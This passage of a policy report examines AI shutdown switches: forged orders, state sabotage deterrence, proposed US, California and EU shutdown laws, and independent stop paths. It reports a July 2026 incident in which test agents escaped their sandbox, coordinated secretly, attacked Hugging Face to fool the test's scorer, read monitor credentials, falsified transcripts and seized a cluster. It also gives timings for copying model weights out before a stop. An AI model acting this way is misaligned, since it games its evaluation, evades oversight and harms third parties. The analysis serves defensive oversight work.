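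Part of this danger already exists, because a utility can cut off a data centre today. Naming the utility as a holder gives its staff no new physical ability, but once they have practised obeying an emergency shutdown order quickly, an attacker has more reason to forge one. The utility needs a way to check orders that doesn't depend on the same phone line or login as the order itself.

Some critics think the risks of kill switches outweigh any benefit. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes the bipartisan effort to require them. The worry is most convincing for one switch that can stop every important model, because whoever captured it could cause enormous disruption. It is weaker for separate switches that each control a single site.

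Each body could have independent authority to stop the part of the system it controls, with no body having sole authority over the whole. For example, if a model runs at three sites, the operator in Oregon could halt the machines there at once. An attacker who bribed that operator's manager would stop only the Oregon site, and the model would keep answering requests at the other two. To stop the model completely, the attacker would have to corrupt someone with authority over each site or take over a body that can command them all, such as the developer. Commands that cover all sites could therefore require a second body's agreement when there is time to ask for it.

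If only one party at each site can stop the machines, a single unwilling operator could keep its part of the model running. Each site therefore needs at least two parties with different employers and different ways of stopping the machines. A local authority that controls an outside breaker would be a better second party than a utility if the breaker also disconnected the batteries and generators.

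Restarting the model should require more holders to agree than stopping it, as it does with a quorum of employees. But if every holder had to consent, a single captured holder could keep the model off indefinitely and demand payment. Requiring only most of the holders to agree avoids this, and a legal right of appeal can settle remaining disputes.

### Sabotage between rival states

Some strategists would give the power to stop an AI project to its owner's enemies as well. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued for this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. Hendrycks and Khoja defended the idea later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

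The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it first could gain an advantage that no rival could overcome. As Wildeford summarises the reasoning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, the leader could use its AI to build still more powerful systems and to improve its cyber-attacks and defences. If the state lost control of its AI instead, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would suffer in either case, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would expect this and hold back. This result is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

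Sabotage could begin with covertly spoiling a training run, then escalate to open cyber-attacks and finally to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the proposal treats physical attack as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the threat of sabotage may be enough to slow both sides, because countries could restrain their own projects to avoid provoking an attack.

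The rival in this scheme has no legitimate right to stop the model, so it is not an overseer in the ordinary sense. The model's owner would see any sabotage as a false stop. The scheme resembles independent kill authority only because either side can act without the other's consent.

### What deterrence implies for hardening

Deterrence by sabotage works only if state operations succeed, and SL5, the top of RAND's scale, is meant to defeat those operations. *Against racing to AGI* questions how vulnerable large, state-backed AI projects are to cyber-attack, and warns that better monitoring could make covert sabotage harder too. If cyber-attack and covert sabotage both stopped working, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. A state that hardened its data centres against theft could therefore force its rival to choose between doing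 nothing and starting a war.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) explains that MAIM also calls for protecting weights and algorithmic secrets from rogue actors such as terrorists. A developer would have to keep out criminals while leaving a rival superpower some way to interfere. On RAND's scale, that would mean roughly SL3 and no higher.

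Such a middle level would be hard to maintain as attackers' tools improve. It would also expose the weights to theft, because an intruder who can get far enough into a network to spoil a training run may be able to copy the model instead. A rival that set out to stop a dangerous system could then run a second copy of it.

In theory, a state could protect the weights fully and leave only the power lines or cooling equipment exposed to sabotage, since destroying these would not let anyone steal the model. But terrorists could attack them too. Backup generators would also reduce the effect of a power cut, and the owner could reload the model elsewhere from a stored copy of the weights, so sabotage would delay the project but not end it.

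### Objections and replies

A rival can deter a project only if it knows about it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe one another's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. A state that underestimated a rival's project would fail to act in time, while one that overestimated it might attack a harmless data centre and provoke retaliation. Secret locations, air gaps and small cleared staffs make weights harder to steal, but they also make these mistakes more likely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise argues that stability requires each side to have enough visibility into the other's work and the ability to sabotage it.

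Escalation is the more frightening problem. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing a threat of this kind have sometimes launched preventive wars. Under MAIM, states would strike first, in peacetime, based on their judgement of someone else's research, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack.

Defenders of MAIM reply that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects whether or not anyone recommends it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage, and that stabilising measures could turn this temptation into deterrence. The original proposal includes agreed steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and greater transparency about what happens inside the data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* agrees that a regime of threatened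 sabotage may emerge by default, and notes that states have often sabotaged one another's military technology.

This reply is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, which states may attempt anyway, but a much weaker reason to leave model weights exposed. States could get the visibility that deterrence needs from inspections instead of break-ins. Scher and Thiergart propose that foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could reveal more. The host country would have to accept that inspectors would also learn the building's layout, which would help a saboteur.

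Hardening makes this kind of oversight easier in one way. Inspectors can verify that a model has stopped only if they know where all its copies are, and a stolen copy could be anywhere. To monitor every running copy, Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watching that data centre closely.

Rival states could also agree in advance on how to halt each other's projects without attacking them. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to periodic inspections or to controls at data centres, which could include kill switches for chips. They consider weight security less ready because it needs significant work, and controls built into the chips even less ready because there are no working prototypes. With a jointly controlled switch, neither state would need to sabotage the other's project, but each would have to trust that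 the other could not use the switch to gain a lead.

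## Laws that let governments order a shutdown

Rival states may need years to agree on a shared shutdown switch, but each government can already make rules for the companies on its own territory. A shutdown law has to settle whether a developer must be able to stop its model, who may order it to, and what protects the order from forgery and abuse. American lawmakers began to consider the subject seriously after several AI incidents in the summer of 2026. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. They find it still unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. By then the US government had already used an export law to force two models offline.

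### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday that gave no details of the security concern behind it.

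The order was an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model. This applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. LBC (2026) reports that Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

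The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Outsiders had only Anthropic's account, because the company ran these tests itself and the government had not published its evidence.

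The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions. One lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when exports might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

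On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about two and a half weeks offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless requests more often.

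Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the same standard would halt almost all new releases if applied across the industry. It accepted, though, that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

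The order ended user access but did not require Anthropic to stop running the models. American employees could apparently have kept using both models, so an order like this would do little about a model that was causing harm inside the company. The order's effect was also far broader than the government had asked for, because Anthropic could not carry out the narrower stop. Partners using Mythos 5 to defend computer networks lost access for two weeks. If any of the excluded foreign employees had helped monitor the models or operate their stop controls, the order would have weakened those safeguards too.

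The order was genuine, but it would have been easy to imitate. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to companies without publishing them. A saboteur would also send an urgent, confidential letter with few details, late on a Friday. Anthropic had been working with the department for weeks and knew whom to call. A company without such contacts might have had to risk either obeying a fake order or defying a real one.

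### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a procedure for ordering a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, and it has not become law. It would apply to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. A company would be covered if it met all three of these conditions:

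- It operates such a system, or one that incorporates it.
- It offers the system to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The second and third conditions leave a large gap, because the Act would probably not cover models used only inside the company that developed them, and these may be the most dangerous ones. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own researchers would neither offer it to others nor earn revenue from it directly.

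The revenue test would also exclude the mid-sized hacking firm in the Brown University scenario. The original developer could not stop that firm's adapted model. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to an article on his office's website.

Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. It could use these updates to close some of the gaps, and the bill already requires it to consider how a model's weights are made available. It would also have to consider the burden on small businesses.

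### What companies would have to be able to do

The Act would require covered companies to maintain the technical means to do four things:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or Homeland Security considers risky;
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference, and it does not mention training. A company could therefore argue that it had obeyed a shutdown order while still training a successor model. Homeland Security would need to settle in its rules whether a shutdown covers training and the copies that a company's own staff and agents use.

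*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bill that aims to make it possible to throttle, suspend or shut down the most powerful AI systems. Homeland Security would have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

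The binding rule on shutdown capability is due within 90 days, but the government has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for how to shut a model down. Companies might therefore have to build their shutdown switches three months before they see those standards.

### What would trigger an order

The government could order a stop only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

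- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system escapes control, which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples in the bill include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

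The loss-of-control trigger is by far the broadest. Read literally, it might cover a coding agent that deletes a test it cannot pass, since nobody intended that goal. The government would have wide discretion over when to call such behaviour an incident, but its response would have to be proportionate.

The triggers are strict in other ways. The government could issue an emergency order only after an incident had happened, so a credible warning that a model was about to cause deaths would not be enough unless the model had also concealed something or escaped control. The graduated measures in the company's own plan could start earlier, once there was a credible risk.

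Anthropic's June case would probably not have met the Act's conditions. Researchers had found a bypass, but Anthropic knew of no harmful result, and there was no sign that the model had hidden anything or resisted a shutdown. But the Act would not have prevented the June order, because it leaves the Commerce Department's export powers unchanged. An official who could not meet the Act's conditions might still try to use those powers.

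Theft of weights by a person is not a covered incident either, unless it leads to one of the listed harms. Otherwise, the bill covers theft only where the AI system itself gains access to its weights.

### The order, the appeal and the fines

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through the head of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Consultation would not give either of them a veto. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and operating records, notify users as far as it could, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through audits, operating data or on-site inspections.

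A company that objected could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, so a company that used the full 48 hours could wait a week for a decision. A request left unanswered would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for restarting the model.

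Keeping the model off during an appeal is reasonable if shutdown orders are justified often enough. Suppose that a shutdown costs $50 million a day, while a model that really was dangerous would do $10 billion of harm a day. Leaving the order in force is then better if at least one order in about 200 is justified. If filing a petition suspended the order, a company could keep a dangerous model running for days just by filing one. A faster hearing would reduce the cost of mistaken orders without creating that loophole.

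Most violations of the Act would carry a fine of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A company that barely met the $500 million revenue threshold would take in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be ruinous. It would equal a full day's revenue for a company that takes in $7.3 billion a year. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion would take in about $82 million a day and could afford to pay $20 million to stay online. The government would then have to rely on the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order.

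### A duty to have a switch, but not to guard it

The AI Kill Switch Act has no rules on how a company should confirm that a shutdown order is genuine or secure the shutdown mechanism against intruders. Two clauses address related risks. The bill counts sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction as a covered incident, which addresses attempts to block a shutdown but not attempts to cause a false one. It also exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, so a saboteur could not use such a request to obtain the design of a shutdown mechanism.

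Under the bill, the government would send its order to the company, whose staff would act on it, so the company would not have to open a new route into its systems. An air-gapped site could comply with a staffed stop point and no outside connection. A company in a hurry to meet the deadline might instead give its existing administrator accounts a remote stop command, which the bill would also permit. A thief who took over one of those accounts might reach the weights as well as the stop command.

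Verifying a shutdown also requires care, because some methods could help a thief. Electricity readings and a short log would not, but a permanent feed of operating data or unrestricted access to the server rooms might.

Homeland Security could deal with all this in its rules by requiring companies to keep stop accounts separate from accounts that can read weights, test the mechanism regularly, and agree with the government in advance on how to check an order. The bill does not require the department to consider any of these measures, though it lists several other factors. The phrase "as soon as practicable" does leave time to call a known duty officer, and a fine would require notice and a chance for a hearing.

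Feldgoise and colleagues point to two other federal proposals for AI kill switches, Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean. Neither had become law when they wrote in November 2026. They note that only some of the current proposals would also let officials order a company to use its switch. A law without that power would require a developer to be able to stop its model but let the developer decide whether to do so.

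### California

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large AI models both to be able to shut them down fully and to protect them against unauthorised access. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On the same day, he announced a law expanding the state's assessments of how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure (Governor of California, 2024), but these assessments do not give anyone the means to stop a threat.

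Two years later, Newsom revived parts of the vetoed bill in an executive order of 18 September 2026, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Wright (2026), in *Newsom signs executive order to consider AI regulation*, describes the order as a step towards considering regulation, with a kill switch among the proposals. The order did not itself require any company to build one.

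Five days later the governor named four outside experts to advise on the recommendations. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that one option they were to consider was placing independent verifiers inside AI companies. A verifier could watch a shutdown drill and report honestly on whether it worked, which a company might be reluctant to do. The verifier would also be another insider whom a thief could bribe. Watching a drill does not require access to the weights, so the state could ask companies to let verifiers observe drills without giving them that access.

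Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations published on 18 November. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations go further than SB 1047 because state officials could order a shutdown themselves. The verification requirement is also promising, since a switch that has never passed an independent test may not work.

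The shutdown proposals are not law. Newsom has signed two related bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Neither lets the state order a shutdown, though the organisations they cover could later check whether companies' shutdown switches work.

### Britain and the European Union

The British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, including a proposed amendment on data centres. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) takes its headline from the objection that American superintelligences would overwhelm Britain anyway. A power over British data centres could stop the machines in Britain if an American developer refused to, though it could not stop a model running in the United States.

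A legal power to shut down data centres need not put model weights at risk, because an operator can cut the electricity without access to the weights. A law that let ministers order an operator to shut down a data centre would be safer than one that gave ministers their own remote switch.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires providers of the models with the greatest systemic risk to protect them, and the physical infrastructure they run on, against cyberattack. But withdrawing a model from the European market is closer to ending user access than to a shutdown, because the developer could keep running it for its own purposes or for customers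 elsewhere.

The June order affected Europe even though no European authority took part in it. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. A hospital or bank that relies on an American model can lose access because of an order it has no say in. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company that received the order could use the bill's appeal process, so foreign customers would have no recourse there.

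| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Must the developer be able to stop? | Who may order a stop | Does it require a route that an attacker could use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June export-control order | Lifted on 30 June | No | Commerce Department | No, but a forged letter could cause a false stop |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Yes | Homeland Security | No, but it would permit an unsafe one |
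| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | No official directly; the state could sue | No, and it required protection against intruders |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | Yes, with verified protocols | The state | Depends on the eventual law |
| EU AI Act | Law | Not explicitly, for general-purpose models | European Commission, for market withdrawal | No, and the riskiest models need protection |

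### Developers that will not or cannot stop

The main reason to let governments order a shutdown is that a developer may refuse to use its own switch because of the cost. A legal order also makes the decision easier for a cautious executive, who no longer has to explain to investors why the company went offline while its competitors did not.

The developer may also have lost control. Criminals could be blackmailing its managers, or an intruder could have taken over its administrator accounts. The AI Kill Switch Act would help much less here, because the government would send its order to the same managers and rely on the same accounts. Officials would need the power to give orders directly to a cloud company or a data centre operator. A large cloud company that sells access to a model might meet the Act's conditions, but a data centre operator that only rents out space and electricity would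 not.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's power at short notice. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry it out. A law could name the operators that must obey an emergency order and require each to keep a staffed contact point and a switch that also disconnects its backup power.

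### Misuse, mistakes and a single target

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company it disliked. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in February 2026 according to Just Security, or in March according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). When only Anthropic's models came under export controls in June, some observers suspected that the government was targeting the company. The public evidence does not prove this. Someone had reported a bypass, and Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models' hacking abilities gave some basis for concern. But because the government kept its reasons private, it could not easily dispel the suspicion.

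Defined triggers and court review make misuse harder, which is an argument for passing a specific law instead of relying on export controls. The AI Kill Switch Act would also require a report to Congress on each order, though it sets no deadline. Announcing each order and its legal grounds within a day or two would be a stronger check. The technical details of the switch could stay secret, since a court or the public can judge the reasons for a shutdown without knowing how the company carried it out.

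Officials acting in good faith may also be wrong, particularly when they know less about the model than its developer does. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June order removed two models for weeks over something that older models could also do. A graduated response, such as blocking the reported technique while the government and the company examined the evidence, might have been enough. The AI Kill Switch Act supports this approach by requiring proportionate action.

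Any sudden shutdown would disrupt services that depend on the model. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner that a mandatory shutdown switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without solving the problem of a rogue AI. They prefer rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. Those measures would reduce the number of emergencies and make mistaken shutdowns less harmful, but none of them halts a model that is already causing damage, so they work better alongside a shutdown power than in place of it.

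The most direct threat to security is that one government office could stop several companies' models. An attacker who controlled that office's email could send convincing orders to every major developer at the same time. The staff who receive the orders are the best protection, provided they can reliably check that an order is genuine. Signed orders and call-backs would work here as they do inside a company. An order covering one model might need one official's signature, while an order covering several developers could need a second signature from another department.

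A government that distrusts developers may eventually want a direct connection to their shutdown switches so that it doesn't have to rely on their staff to obey. None of the measures in the table requires such a connection. It would bypass the employees most likely to notice a forged order, and it would put an intruder in the government's network one step closer to the machines that hold the weights. If a legislature required one anyway, the safest version would be a one-way link that accepts only a signed stop command.

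## When the AI itself is the intruder

A forged order or a stolen login usually comes from a person, but the intruder can also be the model that the overseers want to stop. If the model is copying its own weights to an outside computer, halting it in time also prevents the theft, whereas halting it doesn't affect a theft by a person. The model already runs on the machines that guards and locked doors protect, and staff may have given it credentials for its work.

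Some security measures also make a shutdown more dependable. Limits on outgoing data give overseers more time to halt a model before a complete copy gets out. If each task has its own login that works for only one system and expires after an hour, a misbehaving model can't use it to reach the weights or the stop controls. Staff can also cancel the login to limit what the model can do while they prepare to halt it.

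A shutdown system that depends on software the model writes or administers is unreliable and puts the weights at risk. Suppose a company lets a model maintain the program that shuts down its servers. The model could break the program by mistake or change it on purpose, and the administrator rights it needs for this work might also give it access to the weights. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks tamper with software that other people will install. A model can suggest changes to the shutdown software, but people should review each change and sign it with a key that no model can use.

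### The July 2026 incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the test with some safeguards turned off and that the agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat and escaped through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

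The agents also used this service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research studied the messages and counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

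| Time (UTC) | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through the package service | An internal team notices at around this time, but the tests continue |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and staff trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that stopping the run is unnecessary |
| 5 July | A second alarm follows the collapse of the package service | OpenAI takes the service offline and revokes credentials; tests resume on 7 July |
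| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain internet access | None |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server | None by OpenAI |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face | Hugging Face has cut network access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A third alarm concerns OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigate |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Agents have gained administrator control of a research cluster | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |

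Hugging Face defended itself without knowing whose agents were attacking it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the intrusion lasted about four and a half days and ended after the security team cut network access. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had already ended by the morning of 12 July, so the attack was probably slowing down before then.

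Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were behind the attack. OpenAI began stopping the runs six days after the last action at Hugging Face, and only because agents had moved on to OpenAI's own network. In the 5 hours and 34 minutes between the third alarm and the first steps to stop the runs, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials to silence the tool.

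In August, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) asked OpenAI when it had fully stopped the agent. The answer depends on what counts as a stop. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on 20 July. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work involving the model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint of the same family. A complete stop took ten days from the third alarm, although nothing suggests that a model had hidden the last checkpoint. OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage, which makes them harder to steal and to restart.

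Outsiders have scrutinized the account of what happened on OpenAI's own network less than the account of the Hugging Face attack. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026) complained that the METR and Redwood investigators could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its key findings. The full extent of the agents' activity is also in dispute. Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, citing new evidence of a wider campaign in which agents hijacked public websites to coordinate.

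### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

The monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff who investigated saw no need to stop the run. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alarm is false. This rule would have required a pause in June if it had covered that alarm, because staff had confirmed that the suspicious activity was real.

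OpenAI gave lawmakers its account in a letter that became public in early September. According to Casar, the letter was dated 31 August and referred the lawmakers to the company's published reports, which contain the 30-minute rule. The letter also mentioned the "automated shutdown capabilities" that Reuters reported. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, notes that OpenAI did not provide the logs the lawmakers had requested, and that for now people still carry out the process.

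Casar called the reply insufficient. One of his unanswered questions was about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the reports. If they are true, the 30-minute rule would not have helped in those tests, because it takes effect only when a monitor raises an alarm.

The 30 minutes are only part of the delay. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, so an hour could pass before they have to pause anything. The company is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page, much as a licence lapses if nobody renews it.

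### Time to halt and time to copy

Whether an hour is fast enough depends on how quickly the weights can leave. The copying time is the size of the file divided by the data rate. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, so at one gigabit per second a copy takes:

**16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4 hours 27 minutes**

The table applies this calculation to four data rates and four delays. The third delay starts with OpenAI's alarm on 19 July, and the fourth starts with the agents' return to the internet on 8 July. Both end when the first runs were stopped.

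| Outgoing data rate | Time for a full copy | Gone after 30 minutes | Gone after 1 hour | Gone after 5 h 34 min | Gone after 11 days 17.5 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | All | All | All | All |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4 h 27 min | 11% | 23% | All | All |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 1.1% | 2.3% | 12.5% | All |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 63% |

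At ten gigabits per second, the copy finishes before the 30 minutes are over. At one gigabit, a stop within an hour would prevent a full copy, but OpenAI's response on 19 July would have come more than an hour too late. OpenAI does not list model weights among the things the agents took in the actual incident. One file they took was 731 megabytes, less than a two-thousandth of the size of a two-terabyte model.

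The last column matters most because copying can start long before an alarm. Even with a cap of ten megabits per second, the agents would have had time to copy out well over half of the weights. A company could also use a device at the network boundary to limit the total data leaving each day. With a limit of 20 gigabytes a day, a full copy would take 100 days.

Such tight limits suit research models better than popular public services. The busy model in the earlier example needs a connection of 32 megabits per second, which would be fast enough to copy out two terabytes in under six days. A file a quarter of that size would take a quarter of the time.

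If staff can cut a site's outgoing connection without shutting down the model, they can stop the copying within seconds and then take longer to decide about a shutdown. Hugging Face's security team also cut network access. Cutting the connection preserves the chips' memory for investigators, but the model can still do damage inside the building.

A limit at the boundary also does not prevent copying within the company. Copying a two-terabyte model between two groups of machines connected at 400 gigabits per second takes 40 seconds. People can't respond that fast, so the company has to control in advance which machines can load the weights, for example by refusing decryption keys to all others. A stop order should also cover every machine that could be running the model, not only those where the alarm was raised.

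### Making the stop path independent

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. A company that runs such a model therefore cannot assume that the network carrying a shutdown command is safe. The test was easier than a real break-in because, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, no security team was watching and a setup error gave the model a head start. But a real network may also be unwatched at night, and a model that works inside a company also has a head start.

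A stop path is independent if no single fault or intrusion in the system the path controls can also disable it. It needs its own power, communications, credentials and staff, because sharing any of these with the model's systems could let one failure disable both. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from what happened in July, recommending several independent controls and warning that models may attack the controls.

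Suppose an alarm sounds at 03:00 at the Ohio data centre from the earlier example. A meter at the network boundary shows data leaving at one gigabit per second, far more than usual. The control room's screens, which get their information from the data centre's main network, show normal activity. One engineer is on site. The table compares two ways of building the stop path.

| | Shared with the model's systems | Independent |
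|---|---|---|
| Power | The breaker opens only on command from the main network | The engineer opens the breaker by hand, which also disconnects batteries and generators |
| Communications | Stop commands and calls for help use the main network | A separate phone line, with the numbers printed beside it |
| Credentials | The stop account uses the company's ordinary login service | A physical key that opens only the breaker panel |
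| Staff | The model's own team must approve, and its members are asleep | The engineer belongs to a different team and may act alone |

The engineer must decide whether to believe the meter or the screens. An intruder who controls the main network could be sending out the data and falsifying the screens at the same time, so the screens cannot prove that the alarm is false. Only a source the model cannot alter, such as a second meter on the outgoing cable, can prove that.

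False records are a realistic concern. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, and OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors see. A falsified record would still mislead an engineer who relied on it.

With the shared design, the engineer may trust the screens and wait for the day shift at 08:00. If the copying began when the alarm sounded, it finishes at 07:27. If the engineer is suspicious and sends a stop command, the screen may confirm a halt that has not happened.

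With the independent design, the engineer pulls the outgoing cable at 03:05, when less than 2 percent of the weights have left. The engineer then phones the operators in Oregon and Norway, opens the breaker at 03:10 and checks the electricity meter to confirm that the machines have stopped. If the alarm was false, the company loses one site for a few hours while the other two keep serving customers. That loss is small enough to let one person act without a second approval.

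The engineer is still a weak point, since one person can fall ill, fall asleep or believe a caller who says the alarm is a drill. The company could give someone outside the building a direct view of the boundary meter and a separate way to cut the connection. The connection could also close automatically if nobody acknowledges the alarm within ten minutes. At one gigabit per second, about 4 percent of the weights would have left by then.

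### Automatic stops and their false alarms

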